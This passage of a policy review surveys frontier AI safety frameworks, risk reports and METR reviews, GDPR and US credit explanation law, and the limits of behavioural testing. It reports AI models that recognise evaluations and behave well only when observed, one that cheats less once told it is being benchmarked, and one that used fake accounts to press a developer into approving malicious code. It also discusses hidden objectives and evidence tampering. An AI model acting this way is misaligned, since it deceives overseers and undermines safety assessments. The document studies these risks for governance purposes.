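Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that a given catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply if competitors do the same. Anthropic itself publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments".

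Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit.

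GovAI on balance preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry seems well founded, since OpenAI had already moved in a similar direction. According to Fortune, OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Since April 2025 it may release a "high" risk model with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

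Anthropic gives competition as its reason, but SB 53 may also have influenced the wording. The law took effect less than two months before version 3.0 and made broken promises punishable, though no public evidence shows that it had this effect.

The main changes in the three companies' documents, with the reasons they gave, are these:

| Date | Company | Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
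| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every three months | Every six months | To avoid rushed tests of lower quality |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | "Containment" | "Security" | None on its page of updates |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | It is not | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk | "High" risk allowed with safeguards | Safety will depend more and more on real-world safeguards |
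| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Described as a minor revision |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | No level for manipulation | Harmful manipulation added | To put its research on manipulation into practice |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Risks kept "below acceptable levels" | A "strong argument", recommended to the industry | No developer can secure safety alone |
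| April 2026 | Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress into one | AI doubles the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Readers could take the old wording to mean researchers' productivity |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Earlier threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Revised threshold | To track the threat more closely |

Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping a public log from which anyone can reconstruct most of this history, including small failures such as a round of tests it finished three days late.

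### How low a risk has to be, and who decides

A "strong argument" is hard to check. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Until such third parties exist, the company that makes the argument also judges it, subject to whatever outside review it arranges.

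OpenAI's equivalent requirement is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new text has stronger requirements for what that means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagrees because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure the company has to be, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It welcomes the new framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the earlier framework had barely covered.

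Google DeepMind judges whether most risks are acceptable by its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without further safeguards could cause severe harm. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* made an exception for misalignment, calling those levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and setting no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The company's approach was to look for a basic ability to reason about how to undermine human control, and to rely at first on automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

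Version 3.1 merged misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. It also introduced "tracked" capability levels in some areas, as Google DeepMind (2025) explains in an update to its earlier announcement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the new levels an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

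Anthropic is the most explicit of the three about interpretability. It plans systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour and tendencies, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", once a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI research doubles the pace of progress. Interpretability is therefore a supporting method, and Anthropic includes it only in its own plan. In the matching recommendation to the industry, the company asks for evidence that models have no dangerous goals without naming a way to obtain it. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on what a model can do, so either company can decide whether a model has crossed one without knowing how the model works.

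For today's models, Anthropic accepts a less demanding case against sabotage, which "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As under the EU code, this argument works only while models are weak, and Anthropic recognises that it will eventually stop working. At the higher threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind the risk assessment, and people would have to consider that a model might have tampered with the evidence.

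### What goes into a system card

Most of the evidence in system cards comes from behavioural evaluation. In November 2025, Google DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro that compared the model with the framework's capability levels and included tests of whether it could evade oversight or work out facts about its own situation. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI used a monitor to count how often the model's chain of thought showed signs of deception. The chain of thought is also an output, and OpenAI found this kind of evidence less reliable by the time of GPT-6 Astra.

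Other passages describe process, such as the company's decision that a model had not crossed a particular threshold. These decisions have become harder to defend with test results. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, it repeated a warning from the system cards of that model and its predecessor that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

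Findings about a model's internals are the rarest kind, and one of the clearest is in Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did better than its predecessors in tests for misalignment, but its output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Its good scores could therefore have meant that it behaved well only in situations that looked like tests.

To find out, researchers compared the model's activations on scenarios from such tests before and after the later stages of training. Several of the features that had grown most represented fake or suspicious content. They then suppressed such features, ran the tests again and measured how often the model misbehaved. As a control, they did the same with random features.

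In some of the tests, the model misbehaved more often when it could no longer represent the scenario as suspicious. It still misbehaved less often than, or about as often as, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that these representations were responsible for part of the model's good behaviour.

This is better evidence than a test score, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. No set of prompts could have shown so directly whether the model behaved well only because it was being observed. But a model also needs a sense of what is fake to recognise a scam or a trap, so suppressing that sense may have changed the behaviour partly by making the model more gullible. The researchers may also have missed other representations of the same idea. An assessor could use the result to discount the good scores, but not to conclude that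 the model was aligned.

### Eight claims about misalignment

System cards appear with individual models, so Anthropic now makes the case about its overall risk in a separate series of reports. The first, a practice run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions leading to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out that the rating had risen from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

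Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument on misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The next three cover known misalignment, severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that would appear in every context, and severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Two more are that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The last two defend the choice of threats and address the possibility that someone deliberately made a model misaligned.

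Anthropic bases the third claim, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, on four things: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

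Separate pieces of evidence that a model is safe add less to each other if they could fail for the same reason. Suppose two methods would each miss one badly misaligned model in ten. Together they would miss only one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but possibly as many as one in ten if a model that recognises tests can fool both. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models comes partly from assessments like the one it used on its newest model, so that confidence and the new assessment are probably not independent evidence. The limitations Anthropic lists for its case include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, stronger hidden capabilities, and sudden changes as models grow.

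Much of the rest describes Anthropic's own practices, including its sandboxes, reviews of code changes and automated monitoring, and discloses things that went wrong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and repeated grading pressure on the models' chains of thought. The grading pressure weakens other evidence, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The security blogger adds that a classifier meant to block help with weapons had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic did not notice at the time.

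A company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to volunteer these facts. Readers can also use them without determining what happens inside the model.

### METR's agreement and its doubts

METR has reviewed this series of reports from the start. It agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, partly because the models were not capable enough to do much damage. METR (2026) cautioned in its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken the alignment assessment.

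In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but criticized it much more sharply. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

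Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published text would have overestimated monitoring, one of the main barriers in the argument.

The agreement and the criticism are consistent, because weak safeguards may be enough when a model isn't capable of getting past them. This reasoning gives little comfort about the next model. Each gain in capability weakens the support that METR found most convincing, leaving more of the case to rest on evidence from alignment tests and safeguards, which METR trusted less.

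The conditions of the review limit what it can establish. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints part of Anthropic's board, has had the power to request such reviews, and it must approve the reviewers.

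METR got much deeper access for its work on automated research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and adds that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

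The reason for the redactions has some merit, since faster AI research everywhere is one of the dangers under review. Still, the public can read METR's conclusion but has to take most of the evidence behind it on trust. METR was able to disclose that material had been redacted and describe the kind of evidence that was missing, much of which it says could be interpreted in several ways.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that third parties achieve little by "verifying" companies' claims about loss of control, because the claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra takes part in METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. She would prefer investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other companies can copy what works, outside scientists can join in, and readers can tell a good evaluator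 from a lenient one. She accepts that trade secrets make full openness impossible. Most rules require forms and policies, whereas she wants more disclosure of a kind that lets sceptical scientists reach their own conclusions.

### Scoring safety and scoring transparency

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks that developers cite as evidence of safety measure anything apart from general ability. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce dozens of language models' scores on ordinary capability tests to the one number per model that best captured the differences between the models. Then they calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number.

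Scores on several safety tests closely followed models' general capability. For well-known tests of truthfulness and of ethical knowledge, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 means that ranking models by safety score and by capability gives the same order. A developer could therefore have reported progress on safety just by training a larger model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. Measures of bias were much more weakly correlated with capability.

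A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model needs accurate knowledge to give true answers, and users benefit from correct answers whatever produced them. The objection is to counting the same improvement twice, as both capability and safety. Ren and colleagues recommended benchmarks that separate the two. In 2025, some of them published one, MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it will contradict that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest.

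The models the study covered are long out of date, so it no longer describes current ones. The problem has since taken another form. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model better aligned or simply taught it to game the alignment benchmarks, and a low correlation between benchmark scores and capability would not settle that.

The best-known measure of transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. It awards one point for each of 100 indicators of what a company discloses, such as how it obtained its training data, how much computing power it used, how it tests the model and how it monitors use after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score across 13 companies was 40, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and companies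 that had not taken part before, so the same firms did not necessarily become that much more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

Since its first edition, the index has used "transparency" to mean disclosure. Its results help buyers see which suppliers will answer questions, and they put some public pressure on those that won't. IBM's score of 95 does not show that anyone can explain why its models give the answers they do, or that the models are safer than a competitor's.

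## Laws that require the actual reasons for a decision

European data protection law and American credit law require companies to give the actual reasons for a decision, whereas a company can comply with most of the rules described so far without knowing why its model produced a particular output. A lender breaks these laws if it gives a rejected applicant reasons that played no part in the rejection, even if its records are complete. These laws are the strongest evidence that compliance rules can require more than paperwork, although a lender can often comply without looking inside its model.

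### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has rules for fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as a loan refusal. Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, so lawyers long disagreed about whether anyone could enforce it.

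The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its assessment, the agency claimed trade secret protection. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

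An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, refused because it thought CK had received enough information, even though the agency had added nothing since. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency owed her the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

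The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The agency had to tell her, in a way she could understand, which of her data it had used, however complex the calculation was. But it could not comply just by sending her an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to use their GDPR right to contest it effectively.

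For the bank with the lending model, the equivalent of the formula would be a file containing the network's weights. That file would be useful to an interpretability researcher but not to a rejected applicant. The judgment therefore distinguishes disclosure from explanation, and the GDPR's duty of transparency requires the explanation to be easy to understand. In the ISO specification's terms, the applicant is entitled to a rationale and not just a justification.

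The court used a recital to interpret a binding article, and found that the article contains "a genuine right to an explanation". This also runs against the usual direction of semantic drift, as seen in the AI Act, where explainability ended up in a non-binding recital.

The right still doesn't require anyone to study a model's internals. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed CK's result. The agency could find this out by varying the input, as under the European model clauses.

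### Who gets to see a trade secret

CK would find it hard to check whether the explanation was true. She can verify her personal data through a separate right of access, but the agency's account of its procedure may involve trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU held that the agency must then give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because national law may not decide the outcome of the balancing in advance.

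Germany's top civil court took up the same question in four cases against SCHUFA, a credit bureau. The issue was whether, and to what extent, SCHUFA must tell people how it arrives at their scores (Janal, 2026, *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*). In October 2026 the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and held that the bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The court also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. The four cases went back to a court in Dresden, so it is still undecided how detailed the explanations must be.

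### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right may not apply when a person takes part in the decision. In the example of the rejected CV, a recruiter confirmed the program's score, so the hospital group could argue that the decision was not fully automated. That argument might fail. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily, and a review of at most twelve seconds suggests that the recruiter did.

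Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) sets out its conditions. The system must be one that the Act lists as high-risk, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way, and that person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

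The hospital group might tell the rejected applicant that the program gave her 48 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that a recruiter confirmed the result. This describes the system's role, and the hospital group could argue that it also covers the main elements of the decision, but it does not explain why she scored 48. A court might well require the reasons "actually applied", as the CJEU did under the GDPR, but the wording of Article 86 is less clear on this point. The duty to explain also falls on the deployer, which often knows little about the model beyond what the provider must tell it under Article 13.

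Article 86's starting date is uncertain too. Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) gives 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification. The article may therefore be of little use before December 2027.

Two courts have asked the CJEU about the right in Article 86. A Sofia court hearing a dispute over a phone company's automated invoices asked whether it may demand "the source code and the algorithm" (*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The other court asked whether an expert satisfies the right by checking an AI-generated result against their own professional experience, as EU Law Radar reports. Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (May 2026) argues that neither case can succeed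 under Article 86 yet, and that both have structural problems apart from timing. This seems right for the invoices at least, since phone bills do not obviously belong on the list of high-risk uses.

### American credit notices

In the United States, the duty to give reasons is much older than today's AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation that implements the law, along with an official commentary.

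The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan, but need not explain how or why it counted against her. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An accurate notice can therefore leave the applicant unsure what to change.

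The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce the law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own method is no defence. In a note, the agency adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate these approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. Few official documents come as close to requiring interpretability in the research sense, though a lender that could prove its reasons accurate by other means would also comply.

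The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) deals with lenders that choose the closest reason on a standard form. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicts income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", for instance by naming the type of shop.

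The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons for the withdrawals. It said that it wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on guidance that had never been binding. It also said that many of its past documents had gone beyond the law, but did not say this of these two in particular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

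The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from the statute and the regulation. A later rule, in force since July 2026, changed other parts of the regulation, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the notices. One change does make the notices less useful against discrimination, because the regulation no longer allows claims based only on a practice's unequal effects. A rejected applicant may still learn that her postcode counted against her, but she would find it harder to challenge this under this law. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce the duty, and a court could reach the same conclusion as the 2022 circular without relying on it, since the circular mostly quoted rules that remain in force.

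### One rejection with two main reasons

These rules assume that a rejection has principal reasons that a lender can find. The commentary accepts several ways of finding them in a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. Both methods require separate points for each factor. If a model's inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another, the lender first has to divide the score between them.

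Suppose a very small lending model uses only the applicant's years in her current job and her savings in thousands of dollars:

score = 20 + years × savings

The pass mark is 40 points. An applicant with two years in her job and $2,000 in savings scores 24 and fails. A typical applicant who barely passes has six years in the job and $4,000 in savings, and scores 44. A typical applicant overall has four years and $8,000, and scores 52.

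The lender could divide the gap among the inputs using Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. This method replaces the applicant's figures with those of the comparison profile one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each input. With the profile that just passes, changing years first adds 8 points, and then changing savings adds 12. In the opposite order, savings add 4 points and years add 16. On average, years account for 12 of the 20 missing points and savings for 8. With the other profile, the same calculation ranks savings above years.

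| Comparison | Missing points | Due to years in job | Due to savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 20 | 12 | 8 | Time in current job |
| All applicants | 28 | 10 | 18 | Savings |

The commentary does not mention Shapley values, and a strict examiner might reject them, but it accepts both of these comparison groups.

Either notice would be accurate for the comparison it uses, but neither identifies the one true main reason. The model used both factors, and both lowered the score. A notice that listed the applicant's income as a reason would be false, because income is not in the formula. The law can therefore rule out false reasons without establishing which true reason is the main one.

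In this case the lender can avoid the problem by naming both factors. With 30 inputs it can't, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The choice of comparison may then determine which four she sees. Order can also matter, because a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may require a lender that relies on a credit score to disclose the key factors behind it in order of importance, according to the CFPB.

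"Main reason" is ambiguous here because the model multiplies its inputs, and multiplication does not determine how much each input contributed to the result. Better interpretability would not resolve this ambiguity, because the model has no hidden mechanism and is already simulatable in Lipton's sense, meaning that anyone can work through it in their head.

The CJEU suggested a kind of answer that avoids any ranking. For example, the applicant could be told that she would have passed with $10,000 in savings, or with ten years in her job. But the $10,000 figure is correct only if she stays in her job, which the answer doesn't mention. If she changes employers and has been in the new job for only one year when she reapplies, she will need $20,000.

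### Explanation Cards

In an October 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose that providers state such conditions in Explanation Cards. A card would accompany an explanation and set out in plain language what people can and cannot conclude from it. The provider would have to work this out, since it can query the model and the applicant can't.

In one example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that saving more than the required amount can't hurt her chances. With a complicated model, both assumptions may be false. Günther and colleagues prove that advice of this kind gives no reliable information about the model's behaviour unless it holds throughout some region around either the suggested values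 or the applicant's present ones.

The sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, tells an applicant that she would get a loan if she had savings of 100 Deutschmarks, provided she does not open a checking account. It also says that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job or another dependant might change the result. A conventional notice that said "insufficient savings" would be accurate but would leave out the condition about the checking account.

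A second card is for doctors who use SHAP to interpret heart disease predictions. For one patient, a plot of SHAP's contributions for age suggested that predicted risk would rise with age. When the researchers changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell because the contributions of other inputs also changed. The card therefore shows the range of changes in predicted risk when age changes among the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor can see that the plot is not a reliable guide to the effect of age.

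Such guarantees are also harder to give for models with more inputs. Suppose that, among similar patients, other inputs cause a variance of at most ε in each input's contribution. A model that adds up separate effects then approximates the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the bound is 400ε, which is a weak guarantee unless the interactions are very small.

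Cards would suit the two conflicting notices. "Compared with applicants who only just passed, you lost the most points for your time in your job" is true, and so is the matching sentence about savings. A lender could still choose the comparison that embarrasses it least, but it would have to disclose that choice. Günther and colleagues suggest that deployers could use cards as a basis for explanations under Article 86, though no law requires them to. The researchers have not tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings. Each method and each use needs its own card, and the two examples cover only models that use tabular data.

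### From one applicant to a frontier model

Under the rule that complexity is no excuse, a lender that can't explain its neural network can switch to a simpler scoring model and stay in business. If legislators applied the rule to frontier models, it would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to build a frontier model whose outputs people can reliably trace to their causes. Some people would welcome a ban, but they should argue for it openly and not present it as a duty to explain.

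A credit notice explains one past decision, whereas a safety assessment concerns what a model might do in situations that nobody has tried. An accurate account of why a model repaired one script correctly does not show that it would leave a monitoring script alone the following week. It is also hard to define a "factor" when the input is a hundred pages of text and the cause of the behaviour may lie in training. Credit law also benefits from applicants who know their own finances and have a reason to dispute a false explanation, but no single person is in that position when a developer reports that its model is safe.

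This kind of requirement fits incidents better, because each incident involves a particular event and output. California requires only a short statement of what happened, and the EU code calls for contributing factors to the best of the company's knowledge. A stricter rule could borrow the standard of credit law and require the developer to report the actual causes. The developer would have to test its account, for example by removing the suspected cause and rerunning the agent many times. It should also have to state its method and comparison, as on an Explanation Card, especially since circuit-level explanations can vary with the method used to find them.

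The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets would be the easiest part to transfer. In METR's work on automated research at Anthropic, the company decided what to redact. Under a similar procedure to the CJEU's, a company would give the full evidence to an authority or a court, which would decide how much others could see. Legislators would first have to give someone a right to that evidence. CK's claim rested on the use of her own personal data, and the public has no comparable claim to a developer's safety tests.

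## Whether interpretability methods can supply evidence for regulators

A duty to report the actual causes of a model's behaviour works only if somebody can find those causes, and some influential people want governments to help find them. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* proposed light rules under which companies would disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended federal investment in interpretability research. Neither called for a law requiring companies to understand a model before releasing it, and in early December 2026 no binding rule in the EU or the United States required this. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues observe in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that laws demand transparency without naming methods that would provide it.

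Some existing rules, such as Annex IV and the EU code, allow evidence from interpretability methods. Before legislators demand more of it, they need to know whether regulators would learn anything from it that they don't learn from ordinary tests, and whether two experts would report the same findings.

### What good test results leave open

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of a model's outputs cannot show that the model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals a harmful aim during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. They accept that these tests are enough for many other claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability.

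How much a clean test record shows depends on how well a model can conceal a hidden aim. Suppose a model with such an aim would reveal it in one test run out of 1,000, independently each time. The chance that it gets through 5,000 runs without revealing it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a clean record would be good evidence that the model has no such aim. If the model would recognise every test and always behave well in it, that chance is 100%, and a clean record provides no evidence about whether the model has the aim.

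Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested before release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic had found similar private thoughts in about 29% of transcripts from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure a trend.

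There is some early evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, describes a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the blogger added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

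Even well-informed organisations can disagree about why a model behaves well in a test. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

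More realistic tests would help, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the environments in which companies deploy models. Seth and Sankarapu doubt that more realistic tests can be enough. They acknowledge that aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests, but argue that physics and chemistry limit the conditions those products face and that engineers know fairly well how the products fail.

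The argument is sound, but it also applies to interpretability. A researcher who finds no deceptive mechanism inside a model may have looked in the wrong place. Seth and Sankarapu concede that mechanistic interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own. Its advantage is that good behavior does not by itself remove a hidden aim from the model's activations, so the aim would have to be concealed there as well.

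### Twenty-one documents coded for an "audit gap"

Seth and Sankarapu also tried to measure how far rules on AI outrun the available evidence. They used five levels of access:

- seeing only a model's outputs
- also reading documents about it
- seeing activations or similar data, usually under a contract
- having the weights, the training data and details of the training process
- having the privileged access of a state authority

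The audit gap is the difference between the level of access that the accepted evidence requires and the level that outside evaluators can get. Estimates of this gap for 21 laws, standards and policies are rated green, amber or red. Green means no gap, amber means that better access arrangements could close it, and red means that nobody outside the companies has the necessary access at scale.

The result depends heavily on how one defines what outsiders "can get". Seth and Sankarapu used the highest level of access that four evaluators (AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. The gaps would be smaller if the definition covered what a regulator could legally compel, at least in the EU, where the AI Office can now request access to a model.

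No document was fully green. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was partly green because most of its claims are about things tests can measure. Sixteen rows were amber, and one, a UN resolution, had no colour. The table has three red rows (the AI Act's high-risk rules, California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047), although the figure in the accompanying text is four.

The red code for SB 53 is hard to defend. Seth and Sankarapu code Article 55 of the AI Act amber, even though they give both laws the same access level, outputs plus documents. The difference comes from claims they believe SB 53 requires, including the absence of hidden objectives. But a company could publish everything the law requires and still admit that it cannot rule out a hidden objective. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties, and they checked only four of the 21 rows against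 the original legal texts.

Both work at Lexsi Labs, a private AI lab, and propose that companies supply mechanistic evidence. If regulators adopted the proposal, labs able to produce or check such evidence would gain business, so there is reason to examine the coding closely. The coding is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement, but the argument about hidden objectives does not depend on it.

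### One model and 15,840 analyses

A regulator given an account of a model's internals would want to know whether another competent analyst would have written the same one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Interpretability researchers have studied this behaviour for years, so it should be a favourable case for agreement.

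Software for finding circuits treats the model as a network of 32,491 connections and selects those that seem to produce the behaviour. The analyst has to make several choices first. Mahale varied seven of them and took every option from published code:

- how to score the importance of a connection (seven options)
- how to ablate the rest of the model (seven)
- which altered sentences to use as replacements (four, for the ablation methods that need them)
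- how to measure whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour (four)
- how strict a threshold the circuit has to meet (three)
- how to phrase the prompts (two)
- which random sample of prompts to use (five)

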